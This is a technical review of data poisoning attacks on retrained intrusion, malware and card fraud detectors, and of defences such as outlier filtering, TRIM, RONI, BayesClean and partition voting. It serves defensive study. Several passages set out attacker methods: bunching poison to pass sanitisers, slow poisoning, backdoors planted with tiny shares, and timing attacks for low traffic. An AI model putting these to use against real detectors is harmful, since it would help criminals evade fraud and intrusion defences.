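# Data poisoning defences in live intrusion detection and fraud systems

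## How live detectors are retrained and where poisoned data enters

Banks, network operators and antivirus companies use machine-learning models to pick out a few harmful events from many ordinary ones. The events change over time, so these organisations retrain the models on recent data, some of which comes from the people the models are meant to catch. An attacker can poison this data by inserting records or labels chosen to make the retrained model err in the way the attacker wants. Researchers have proposed many defences but have tested most of them on a fixed dataset with a single training run, whereas live detectors are retrained repeatedly on changing data.

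### What the detectors take in and put out

An intrusion detection system watches a network or a single computer for signs of attack. Network systems usually analyse flows. A flow is a summary of one connection that records how many packets and bytes went each way, how big the packets were, and how much time passed between them. Host systems read a computer's own records of which programs ran and what they accessed. Both kinds produce an alert, or a score that becomes an alert above some threshold. Some detectors learn from examples labelled as attacks or harmless. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn only what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it.

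A malware classifier labels program files as malicious or harmless. It learns from large collections of files that are already labelled. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attackers can add to such collections by submitting files to shared threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels.

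*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), written with the payment company Worldline, describes a card fraud system in detail. A payment request must first pass the terminal's checks (PIN, balance, card status) and a set of hand-written blocking rules. The system authorises the requests that pass and adds computed features, such as the cardholder's average spending. Hand-written scoring rules and a trained model then score each payment, and investigators phone the cardholders about the most suspicious ones. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the more than 75 million payments in the study. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so the model's practical value depends on how accurate its highest-ranked alerts are.

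### Why a model left alone decays

A trained model applies fixed rules derived from old data, so its errors grow when, for example, a firmware update changes the size of a device's packets. Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the correct label, that makes a trained model less accurate. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses the term only for changes in the behaviours themselves, and calls a shift in how often known behaviours occur "data drift". The wider sense is more useful because an operator may see the same falling score in either case.

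Network traffic drifts as new devices and users join and habits change, according to *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024). In fraud detection, drift is nearly constant because fraudsters whose attempts fail change tactics until something works, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). Honest shoppers' behaviour also changes with the seasons, and the mix of customers reaching a payment check changes whenever the shop updates its login check.

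Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, measured the decay on a laboratory network. They trained a classifier to recognise 21 types of connected device from flow records from late 2021, then did not retrain it for two years. Its F1 score started at 0.974, fell from about mid-2022 and partly recovered in the second half of 2023. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) Six device types stayed recognisable throughout, while eleven declined. The classifier identified devices rather than intrusions, but flow-based intrusion detectors use the same kind of input.

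Performance can fall much further in payments. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, trained a model on a French bank's 2018 card payments from one country. Its F1 score was 21.52% on other payments from 2018 and 0.7% on payments from 2020, after Covid-19 had changed how people bought online. Some of that gap may exist because the bank's records came as two separate datasets, one for each period. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found a far smaller effect over months. Of the 100 cards flagged each day in their 2013 data, an average of 20 were fraudulent when they never updated the model and 24 when they retrained it daily; in 2014–2015 the figures were 23 and 24. The loss in performance from not retraining therefore ranges from slight to severe, which matters because retraining less often would also give a poisoner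 fewer opportunities.

### Kinds of poisoning, and evasion

The crudest aim of poisoning is to degrade the whole model. NIST calls this availability poisoning, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, calls it indiscriminate. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an attack on an intrusion detector can cause so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. Targeted poisoning makes the model err on particular records without affecting how it handles the others. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, so the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input.

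Two further terms describe the attacker's method rather than the aim, and either method can be used for any of these aims. In clean-label poisoning, every inserted record carries its correct label. NIST regards this as a realistic assumption wherever someone other than the attacker does the labelling, as with malware files. Slow poisoning spreads the poison over many retraining rounds so that no single round looks abnormal, so a test with only one training run cannot cover it.

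In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it, but does not tamper with the training data. In a live system, the attacker can also poison the model without meaning to. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) observe in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that records altered for evasion may end up in the data for the next retraining and poison the new model.

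### One turn of the retraining cycle

Retraining begins with data collection. A network sensor records the traffic that crosses it, and a bank's database stores every payment that gets past the blocking rules. Anyone who can send traffic, upload a file or pay with a card can therefore add records. Sending packets costs almost nothing, while someone poisoning a fraud model has to get real payments authorised. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tells operators to ask whether new data come from trusted users or from anyone at all, and for these detectors it is mostly the latter.

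The payments are then labelled, and some labels are more reliable than others. Investigators' verdicts are probably the most reliable, but there are few of them. Cardholders provide more labels when they dispute payments. Every other payment is labelled genuine once enough days have passed without a dispute, so the vast majority of labels in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' account mean only that nobody complained. A fraud that the cardholder overlooks therefore enters the training set as a genuine payment, and a false dispute would add a genuine payment as fraud. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, some recent systems ask the cardholder about very risky payments, for instance by text message. This yields more labels, but they come from whoever has the phone, who may not be the cardholder.

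Intrusion detectors can have a similar default. One that keeps learning from activity on which it raised no alert treats that activity as benign. Some models generate their own labels for new data, which *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists as one update method. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents a host intrusion detector that learns continuously, acknowledges that replaying misjudged malicious activity in training might degrade detection. An outsider who submits to a shared malware feed usually controls the file but not its label.

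The operator then chooses how often to retrain the detector and which period of labelled records to use. This update policy determines how long poison lasts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mostly retrained every day on eight days of delayed labels, so a payment wrongly labelled genuine could be used in eight trainings before dropping out, and a poisoner would have to keep supplying new ones. Azizi and colleagues used cumulative retraining, which keeps every record permanently. A replay buffer, the store of past examples that some detectors consult at each update, has a similar effect. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corruption in the buffer carries forward in time.

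Systems can also select records with a drift detector, a program that flags records unlike the training data to trigger retraining or human review. Drift detectors now run alongside malware classifiers, and Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study attacks on the combination in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. An outsider can try to make records look new to get them selected, or familiar to get them passed over. Azizi and colleagues found that the records a detector chose covered only part of the new behaviour, and that a uniform random sample was better for retraining. They did not test for it, but random sampling also has a security advantage, because an outsider can raise the odds of selection only by sending more records.

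Outsiders normally can't reach the training process itself, but they can still influence it through the old model in two ways. Incremental updates start from the old model's parameters instead of from scratch, so old errors may survive. The old model also decides which payments investigators check. If poisoning has led it to rank some kind of fraud low, investigators won't see those payments, and unless cardholders complain, the frauds will be labelled "genuine" after the waiting period and used to train the next model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat this loop as a source of sampling bias, but a poisoner could also benefit from it.

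The operator tests the candidate model before release. Availability poisoning tends to show up in these tests because it lowers the ordinary scores, but a backdoor may not. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in flow-based models that still performed almost normally on clean inputs. If the test records come from the same stream as the training records, an outsider could have poisoned both.

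The last step is deciding whether to put the new version into service. The NCSC advises operators to treat every retrained model as a new model, to consider running it beside the old one first, and to keep the ability to roll back. Researchers have paid less attention to this step. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) reviews four earlier systems for handling drift, and none of them checks whether a particular retrained candidate should replace the model in service. Outsiders have no part in the decision, but once the new version is live they can see which of their attempts get through and adjust the next ones.

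### Telling drift from slow poisoning

Retraining lets a detector adapt to change, so a poisoner who changes the data slowly enough can shift what it treats as normal. Suppose a detector alerts when a server's nightly outbound traffic is more than 50% above its recent norm, and recomputes that norm every week. Backups that grow by 5% a week will double in a little over 14 weeks without triggering an alert, as the operator wants. An intruder who pads the traffic to grow at the same rate also doubles the alert threshold, and the detector can't distinguish the two cases because the traffic volumes are identical.

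Yudin and colleagues write that drifted records and adversarial ones both lie outside the distribution of the training data, and that a trained model cannot easily tell them apart. Their test adds noise of different strengths to an input and measures how the model's output changes. In preliminary results on network and Android data, it separated the two kinds of record well. But the adversarial records were ones that an attacker had altered to evade detection. Slow poisoning can use records that look far more ordinary, which the test may be less able to distinguish from drift.

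According to joint guidance from the US agencies NSA and CISA and their allied counterparts (2025), gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This may well be right on average. Honest network traffic generally does evolve gradually, according to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026); in one enterprise network, only 1,357 of 42,875 flows sampled in a month had shifted since the month before. But if used to decide which data to train on, the rule would admit slow poisoning, which is gradual by design, and reject honest data that changed abruptly, as online shopping data did during the pandemic.

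Stricter filtering can also remove the legitimate new behaviour that the detector is retrained to learn. Those 1,357 flows are about 3% of the sample. A sanitisation filter, which removes or relabels suspicious records before training, could discard most of that behaviour if it threw out the most unusual 3% of records each month.

True labels would settle many of these cases, but they arrive late, and an intrusion that nobody discovers never gets one. Label delay is the time between an event and the discovery of its true label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a month as an example for card payments, and their experiments assume a constant 7 or 15 days, although real disputes arrive at varying times. Until the true labels arrive, the only recent labels are investigators' verdicts, which mainly cover cards the current model had flagged. Evidence is therefore weakest for recent records that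 raised no alert, which is where a poisoner would want their data to be.

### The static benchmark beside the live system

A static benchmark removes most of these complications. Researchers take one dataset with complete labels, add a known share of poisoned data, train once and measure the damage. Spelter and colleagues' main result comes from such a test, in which poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough to implant a backdoor. These tests also use a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. A white-box attacker knows the target system fully, a grey-box attacker partly, and a black-box attacker not at all. Cinà and colleagues accept that full knowledge is often unrealistic but defend assuming it as a worst case for evaluating defences.

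| | Static benchmark | Live system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | One dataset, collected once | A stream that drifts |
| Labels | Complete before training starts | Late, and often genuine or harmless by default |
| Training | One run | Repeated, daily in the card system above |
| Poison | Researchers set the share | Nobody knows the share, or whether there is any |
| Attacker | Acts once | Can watch the results and adjust |

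The share of poisoned data is a fixed number in a benchmark, but in a live system it changes as the model is retrained. At 0.001%, a million training records would include ten poisoned ones. If an attacker inserts one a day for ten days and the model is retrained on the latest eight days of data, its training set never includes more than eight of them at once. If the model is instead retrained on all the data collected so far, all ten remain, but their share falls as honest records accumulate.

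## How the main poisoning defences work and what they assume

Most poisoning defences try to find the poisoned records and keep them out of training. Others change how the model learns, or look for damage in the trained model and repair it. All except certified defences, which come with a proof, rely on assumptions about the data and the attacker that are more likely to hold on a fixed benchmark than in a live system.

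### Comparing new records with trusted ones

A common kind of sanitisation removes outliers, the records that lie far from the others. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, proposed an outlier filter for models that operators retrain on more data than they can check. The operator checks only a small sample by hand. This sample is the trusted set, a reference that the operator assumes to be free of poison. The filter works in four steps:

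1. Split the trusted set by label.
2. Score each trusted record by its distance from others with the same label, for example the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.
3. Set a cut-off for each label, such as the score that 99% of the trusted records stay below.
4. Score the new records in the same way and discard any above the cut-off for their label.

In the main test, the attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and chose the most damaging records without trying to make them look normal. Adding 20% poison to a set of emails raised a spam classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the outlier filters reduced it to between 11.1% and 13.7%. On images of handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best filters reduced it to about 7%.

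The filters helped much less when the attacker only changed the labels of ordinary records. In that case, the error on the emails was 14.9% with a filter and 18.0% without one. The good results in the main test therefore depend on the poisoned records being outliers, and the attacker decides whether they are.

Some filters use time instead of distance. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes an early one that checks when each record entered the training set. The filter assumes that an attack occupies only short stretches of a long period, which slow poisoning is designed to violate.

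### When honest traffic moves away from the trusted set

Paudice and colleagues warn that poisoned records in the trusted set would corrupt the filter. Drift can also make the filter unreliable, even if nobody tampers with the trusted set. Suppose a filter checks one number per flow, and the trusted records have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the filter keeps everything within three standard deviations of the mean, from 70 to 130, and the values follow a normal curve, it discards about 0.3% of honest records.

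A software update then raises the mean of honest traffic to 125 with the same spread. The filter's upper limit of 130 is now only half a standard deviation above the honest mean. The filter therefore discards about 31% of honest records, nearly all of them above 130, but passes a poisoned record at 128. A model trained on the remaining records has no examples from the upper part of current normal traffic and may well raise false alarms about it.

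Refreshing the trusted set can fix this. If the operator checks a new sample by hand, the limits move to 95 and 155 and the loss of honest records returns to 0.3%. Checking takes time, however, and true labels arrive late. Taking the sample straight from the stream is quicker, but the sample may contain poison. Suppose that 5% of it is poison at 160, which both the original filter and the hand-checked one would reject. The poison raises the mean to about 127 and the standard deviation to about 12.4, so the new filter keeps everything from 90 to 164, including the poison.

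| Source of the trusted set | Mean of honest traffic | Range kept | Honest records discarded | Poison at 128 | Poison at 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sample | 100 | 70–130 | 0.3% | passes | rejected |
| Original sample | 125 | 70–130 | 31% | passes | rejected |
| New sample, checked by hand | 125 | 95–155 | 0.3% | passes | rejected |
| New sample from the stream, 5% poison at 160 | 125 | 90–164 | under 0.1% | passes | passes |

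The operator could instead refresh the trusted set only with new records that passed the old filter. In this example, the upper limit would rise from 130 to 141 at the first refresh and to 150 at the second, even without any poisoned records. A poisoned record at 145 would fail the filter until the second refresh and pass after it. An attacker could also keep adding records just inside the limit to raise it further.

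A larger hand-checked set would help, but Koh and colleagues point out that an operator with enough trusted data could train on that alone. They considered it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting legitimate records that differ from it, and a drifting stream contains many such records.

### Correcting labels by vote

An attacker who can change labels does not need to alter the records themselves, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that such attacks leave no strange-looking records for the victim to notice. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes relabelling records by a vote among their neighbours. For each training record, the algorithm finds the k most similar records and their most common label. If the share of these neighbours with that label reaches a threshold, which the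 operator sets between 0.5 and 1, the record takes that label.

Each test used 100 training records and a trusted validation set of 100 more to choose k. Flipping 20% of the training labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on digit images and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its clean level on the cancer and spam data and close to it on the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling slightly increased the error because it changed some correct labels.

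The researchers expected these mistakes to fall about equally on both classes and so do little harm. That assumption is reasonable for their data, where the smaller class made up at least 37% of each dataset, but in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card data, only about 0.2% of payments were frauds. Most neighbours of an isolated fraud would be genuine payments, so the vote would relabel it as genuine, as a poisoner would want. The operator could exempt frauds that investigators have confirmed, but those are few.

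The method also assumes that the attacker mislabels records, so it doesn't stop clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct. Poisoned records that are close together can also outvote unpoisoned records nearby, and the paper leaves such coordinated attacks to future work.

### Dropping records that fit badly or do harm

Other defences let the model itself identify suspicious records. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, presented an algorithm called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. TRIM needs no trusted set, but the operator must tell it how many records are poisoned. If p of the N training records are poison, then n = N − p are honest. TRIM proceeds as follows:

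1. Pick n records at random and fit a model to them.
2. Measure the model's error on all N records and keep the n with the smallest errors.
3. Fit a new model to those n records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

If most records are honest, they should bring the model close to the correct one. Most poisoned records then fit the model poorly, and the defence discards them. Any that remain fit the honest pattern closely and should do little damage.

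Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound for the best possible choice of n records. For ordinary least-squares regression, if α is the ratio of poisoned to honest records (p/n), the resulting model's mean squared error on some subset of (1 − α)n honest records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's error on all n honest records, or 1.25 times when α is 20%. Extending this result from the subset to honest data in general assumes that honest data do not drift. The bound also may not apply to TRIM's output, because the algorithm can stop at a choice that is not the best. In experiments on health, loan and house-price data with up to 20% poison, TRIM's errors were usually within 1% of the clean model's, far below the bound.

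TRIM did less well in later tests. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) used 26 datasets and found that some types of regression model still made significantly worse predictions after TRIM had cleaned the data. A variant called iTrim did better in almost all cases.

In a live system, nobody knows p, the fraction of training records that are poisoned. If an operator sets p to 10% when there is no poison, the defence discards the 10% of honest records that fit the model worst. After a change in behaviour, these are likely to be the newest records.

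Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) is an older defence that directly tests whether a training example does harm. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, for a spam filter that an organisation might retrain every week. RONI trains the filter with and without a given email, compares the results on validation messages, and discards the email if it does too much harm. Nelson and colleagues tested it against emails stuffed with ordinary words, which made the undefended filter unusable when they were just 1% of a 10,000-message training set. RONI greatly reduced the damage, but the tests of the defence used only 20 training messages and 50 test messages.

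Paudice and colleagues object that retraining for each record is impractical in many applications. RONI also tests records one at a time, which is a bigger problem for live detectors. In slow poisoning, each record may do too little harm to notice, and a backdoor does no harm on validation records that lack the trigger. Drift can also lead RONI to reject honest records, because a record of new behaviour may reduce accuracy on an old validation set.

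### Inspecting and repairing backdoors

In backdoor inspection, the defender runs the training records through the trained neural network and collects its activations, the numbers that its inner layers produce for each record. The network may give a record with a trigger the same label as the rest of its class but for a different reason, in which case the record's activations may look different. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists filters that search for anomalies in these activations, or in the main directions along which the records' features vary. The defender can then remove the suspicious records and retrain the model.

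The same paper mentions a method that repairs the model instead. It identifies backdoored records early in training and then applies gradient ascent to them. This adjusts the model's parameters to increase its error on those records, the reverse of ordinary training, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

These methods assume that backdoored records form the odd group within their class. On a network, the "harmless" class includes traffic as varied as backups, video calls and software updates, and a newly installed device could easily form an odd group too. When a model is updated incrementally, a backdoor may persist in the inherited parameters after the poisoned records have left the training window, so inspecting the current records would not reveal it. It is also unclear what "early in training" would mean for a model that has been learning for months.

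### Training against simulated attacks

Adversarial training began as a defence against evasion. At each training step, the defender makes the small changes to the inputs that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to label the altered inputs correctly. Koh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such techniques had no counterpart for poisoning. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* cites later work that used adversarial training against poisoned data, and work that generated poison during training and mixed it into the batches. A defence designed for bank fraud also relies on artificial examples of fraud.

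The defender has to guess what the attacker will do. Adversarial training usually covers small changes to an input, up to a size the defender chooses. This suits images, where an attacker wants the change to be invisible, but someone poisoning an intrusion detector can send entirely new flows. Training on generated poison covers more kinds of attack, though an attacker who sees one method failing can switch to another.

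Adversarial training also assumes the existing labels are correct. If the training set contains an unreported fraud labelled as genuine, the model will learn to classify slightly altered versions of that fraud as genuine too, so the defence could make this kind of poisoning worse.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

The early tests of sanitisation mostly used attackers who ignored it. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could get past ordinary filters, then designed three that could. Their attacker had white-box knowledge, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The five filters removed:

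- records far from the centre of their class;
- records far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres;
- records that a first model, trained on everything, fitted badly;
- records that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data;
- records far from their nearest neighbours.

The attacks placed poisoned records close together. This defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, because each poisoned record has others beside it, and weakens the filters based on fit and on variation. Filters that use class centres are harder to mislead, since 3% poison barely moves a centre, so the attacker chose positions within their limits. Bunching the poison need not make it less effective. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common kinds of linear classifier, poison at two distinct points can do anything that a more scattered set of the same size can, provided the region that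 the filter accepts is fixed and convex.

On Enron emails, the spam classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, even with the best filter. The error rate rose from 12% to 29% on film reviews and from 1% to 8% on images of dogs and fish, but hardly changed on images of the digits 1 and 7. Earlier work had already shown that the two filters based on class centres protect the digit data against small amounts of poison. How well sanitisation works therefore depends heavily on the data, and a good result on digits is weak evidence that a filter will work on spam, let alone on network flows.

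Regularisation limits how far any single record can move a model, but increasing it generally made the attacks more damaging when the defender used the filter based on distance from class centres, probably because the model then fitted honest records less well too. Secrecy about the training method gave some protection. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the filter that removes badly fitted records greatly reduced the damage, but the other filters improved little. A detector that changes at every retraining might benefit in the same way, though an attacker who can watch its decisions would have a chance to adapt.

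All these attacks were availability poisoning, so release tests on clean records would surely reveal a jump from 3% to 24%. The experiments show that sanitisation alone is not enough against an informed attacker, but they don't test it together with release checks.

### Stealthy poisoning and BayesClean

An attacker may not need to know which defence is in place. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has the training data and the model but no information about the defence. The attacker maximises αL − (1 − α)R, where L is the poisoned model's error on validation data, R is the estimated risk of detection, and α sets the balance between them. The attacker considers only damage when α = 1, while at α = 0.1 the poison stays close to what a clean model would predict.

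The experiments covered loan rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, with poison making up to 45% of the training set. The defences included TRIM, Huber regression (which gives less weight to large errors) and SEVER, which removes records that have an unusually large influence on the model's parameters. At α = 0.1, most of the defences left the linear models with larger errors than no defence. Some did so even at α = 1 when poison exceeded about 15%.

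One reason may be that TRIM and SEVER must be told how many records to reject, and the researchers fixed this at 40% throughout, which discards honest records when there is little poison. However, these defences mostly did well at low shares of poison and worse at high ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that heavy poisoning shifts the model so far that honest records have larger errors than poisoned ones, so the defences remove the wrong records.

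BayesClean works without a trusted dataset or prior knowledge of the share of poisoned records. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value and a standard deviation that reflects both noise in the data and uncertainty in the model's parameters. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it also rejected the flagged records. Poisoned records that deviate from the pattern in the clean data increase the estimated noise, which widens the range of values BayesClean accepts.

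In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number. BayesClean still filtered them out at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean beat most of the other defences once poison passed 20% to 30%, including when the attacker was stealthy. With small amounts of unsubtle poison, it was only competitive with them. DUTI, which unlike BayesClean uses a small trusted dataset, also performed well except on house prices.

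BayesClean therefore has an advantage only when a very high share of the training data is poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such shares are realistic where training data come from many identical sensors, because an attacker who can compromise one can easily compromise the others. That could apply to some industrial networks. Such shares are much harder to imagine in card payments, where an attacker would need to get a fifth of all the training payments authorised to reach 20% poison. The experiments also do not cover backdoors, which Spelter and colleagues planted in flow-based models with 0.001% poison.

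The narrow band could also flag many honest records. If honest errors follow a normal curve, only about 38% of them fall within half a standard deviation of the prediction. The published algorithm compares absolute values, so its exact losses would differ, but an operator who rejected every flagged record could lose much of the honest data. Inspecting the flagged records by hand would be a lot of work.

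The attacker in these tests did not adapt to BayesClean, and the researchers split the data at random to exclude drift. In a live system, legitimate records of new behaviour would also differ from the old pattern and widen the band. BayesClean might then discard fewer of them than a filter with fixed limits would, but it would also admit poisoned records that lie further from the old pattern.

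## What can be proved about detectors that keep learning

A proof covers every attack its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried in an experiment. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved how far an attacker can push an anomaly detector that updates itself after every record. The detector is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How far poison can move a mean

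The detector treats each record as a point in space and keeps the mean of n past points. It accepts a new record that lies within a distance r of the mean and raises an alert on any record further away. Accepted records update the mean. An attacker whose exploit lies outside the radius can send acceptable records that move the mean towards the exploit until the detector accepts it. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current mean and can add records but not alter stored ones. The most effective poisoned record then lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit.

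Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector forgets nothing, the first poisoned record moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on, because each one counts for less in a growing average. After i records the total shift is slightly less than r ln(1 + i/n), so a shift of D radii takes about n(e^D − 1) records. If each new record instead replaces one at the current mean, the average always has n members. Every poisoned record then moves it by r/n, and a shift of D radii takes nD records. Both results match Kloft and Laskov's bounds. With 1,000 stored records, they give:

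| Shift of the mean | Poisoned records if nothing is forgotten | Poisoned records if each replaces one at the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18r | about 200 | 180 |
| r | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 4r | about 53,600 | 4,000 |

A detector that never forgets seems far safer against large shifts, but it adapts ever more slowly to legitimate change. It also has hardly any extra protection against small shifts, which may be all an attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov found that 20 classes of exploit lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 real web requests. Changing which record the detector forgets doesn't help much, because the shift still grows roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned records whether it drops the oldest record, a random one or the new record's nearest neighbour.

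### The pull of honest records

An attacker normally has to share the stream with honest users. Let v be the attacker's share of new records, and d the distance the mean has already moved from the honest mean. Each poisoned record pushes the detector's mean forward by r/n, while each honest record pulls it back by d/n on average, so the average change per record is (vr − (1 − v)d)/n. This change is zero when d = vr/(1 − v), so the shift levels off at that distance. At a 5% share, the limit is 0.053r, however long the attack lasts.

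Kloft and Laskov proved the same limit for the expected shift, and showed that in long runs the random variation around it vanishes as n, the number of stored records, grows. The limit does not depend on n, which affects only how quickly the mean approaches it. With 1,000 stored records and 5% of new records poisoned, the mean covers 95% of the distance to the limit after about 3,150 new records, of which fewer than 160 are poisoned.

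By the same formula, shifting the mean by D radii requires the attacker to supply a share D/(1 + D) of all traffic. Moving it by 2r would take two-thirds of traffic, but the 20 classes of exploit needed only 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation with one of the exploits, the formula predicted a required share of 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

This derivation assumes that the detector accepts every honest record even after its mean has moved, but it would actually start rejecting honest records on the far side, which would raise the attacker's share of what it accepts. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that returns the detector to a safe earlier state and stops updates if the false positive rate exceeds a set level. With a 5% share and a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, their bound on the shift is 0.058r, barely above the original limit. They suggest holding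 new records back, perhaps for 24 hours, to measure the false positive rate before the detector learns from them.

### What drift does to the limit

Both bounds require honest records to come from one fixed distribution. If honest traffic moves, the limit applies to the distance from the current honest mean, not from the starting point. Suppose an exploit lies 0.15r beyond the boundary, out of reach of an attacker with a 5% share. If honest traffic then drifts 0.1r towards the exploit, the detector's mean follows, and poison can add another 0.053r. The total shift is 0.153r, so the detector accepts the exploit. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder, but the operator can't control which way traffic drifts.

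If honest traffic suddenly shifts so far that the detector rejects half of it, only half as many honest records offset those of an attacker who sends 5% of all records. The limit on how far the attacker can move the detector's mean then doubles, to about 0.105r from the mean of the honest records still accepted. The false positive safeguard would probably trigger. It would restore the old mean, which no longer describes honest traffic, and stop the updates that could correct it.

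The attacker's share also changes with the volume of honest traffic. An attacker who sends 5 records for every 95 honest ones during the day has a 5% share. If honest traffic falls to 20 records at night and the attacker still sends 5, the share rises to 20% and the limit to 0.25r, which is enough for all 20 classes of exploit. Whether the mean moves that far before morning depends on n. A small n lets the detector adapt quickly to changes in honest traffic, but it also lets poison move the mean to its limit just as quickly.

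### Voting among models trained on separate records

The bounds above apply to a single kind of detector. Partition voting works with almost any classifier, including neural networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, presented it as follows:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record's content into a number, to assign each training record to one of k partitions.
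2. Train one model on each partition, using a procedure that always gives the same model for the same records.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input and return the most common answer.

One inserted record enters one partition, so it can change at most one model and one vote. This gives a certificate, the number of poisoned records that provably cannot change a particular answer. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a flow is malicious. Nine poisoned records could flip at most nine votes, leaving 26 to 24. A tenth could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi break by a fixed order of the classes. The certificate is therefore ten if "malicious" comes first in that order and nine if it doesn't. Altering or relabelling an existing record counts as one removal and one insertion, so a certificate of nine covers only four such changes.

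Levine and Feizi also obtained a median certificate of nine on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. With 50 models, at least half the test images were classified correctly with a certificate of nine or more, but the ensemble's accuracy was only 70%. Using 250 models reduced the accuracy to 56% and the median certificate to five, because each model had too little data to learn from. On the much easier MNIST set of handwritten digits, 3,000 models gave a median certificate of 509 at 93% accuracy. Results on security data could fall anywhere in this range, and splitting the data does more harm when some classes are rare. If 0.2% of payments are frauds, as in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, a million payments contain 2,000 frauds, or 40 for each of 50 models.

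A computer that opens one connection per second produces 86,400 flow records in a day, so it could exceed a certificate that covers nine poisoned records within ten seconds. A certificate can cover at most half as many records as there are models, so covering a day of such traffic would take at least 172,800 models, all in agreement. Making nine card payments or uploading nine files takes more effort but is still feasible. Unless the operator caps how much each source can contribute, the guarantee is too small for an open stream.

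An attack that exceeds the certificate may still fail. The proof allows for the possibility that a single record completely controls the model it reaches, and most models are surely harder to manipulate than that. An attacker would also have to spread the records over enough partitions, though someone who knows the hash function could do this.

When a detector is retrained, the certificate's limit applies to all the poisoned records in the current training set, including those from earlier days. Suppose the certificate tolerates nine poisoned records and an attacker adds one a day. A detector trained on only the last eight days of data stays within the limit, while one trained on all the data collected so far exceeds it on the tenth day. The certificate also requires each model to be trained from scratch, because parameters carried over from an earlier model can retain the effects of poisoned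 records that have since left the training set. In fraud systems, frauds that a poisoned model fails to flag for investigators also count towards the limit once they enter the training set labelled as genuine payments.

Levine and Feizi also certified a version for attackers who can change labels but not records. On CIFAR-10, it tolerated a median of 392 changed labels at 89% accuracy, because every model could learn from all the images without their labels. In most live detectors, outsiders supply the records and also influence the labels, so this version rarely applies.

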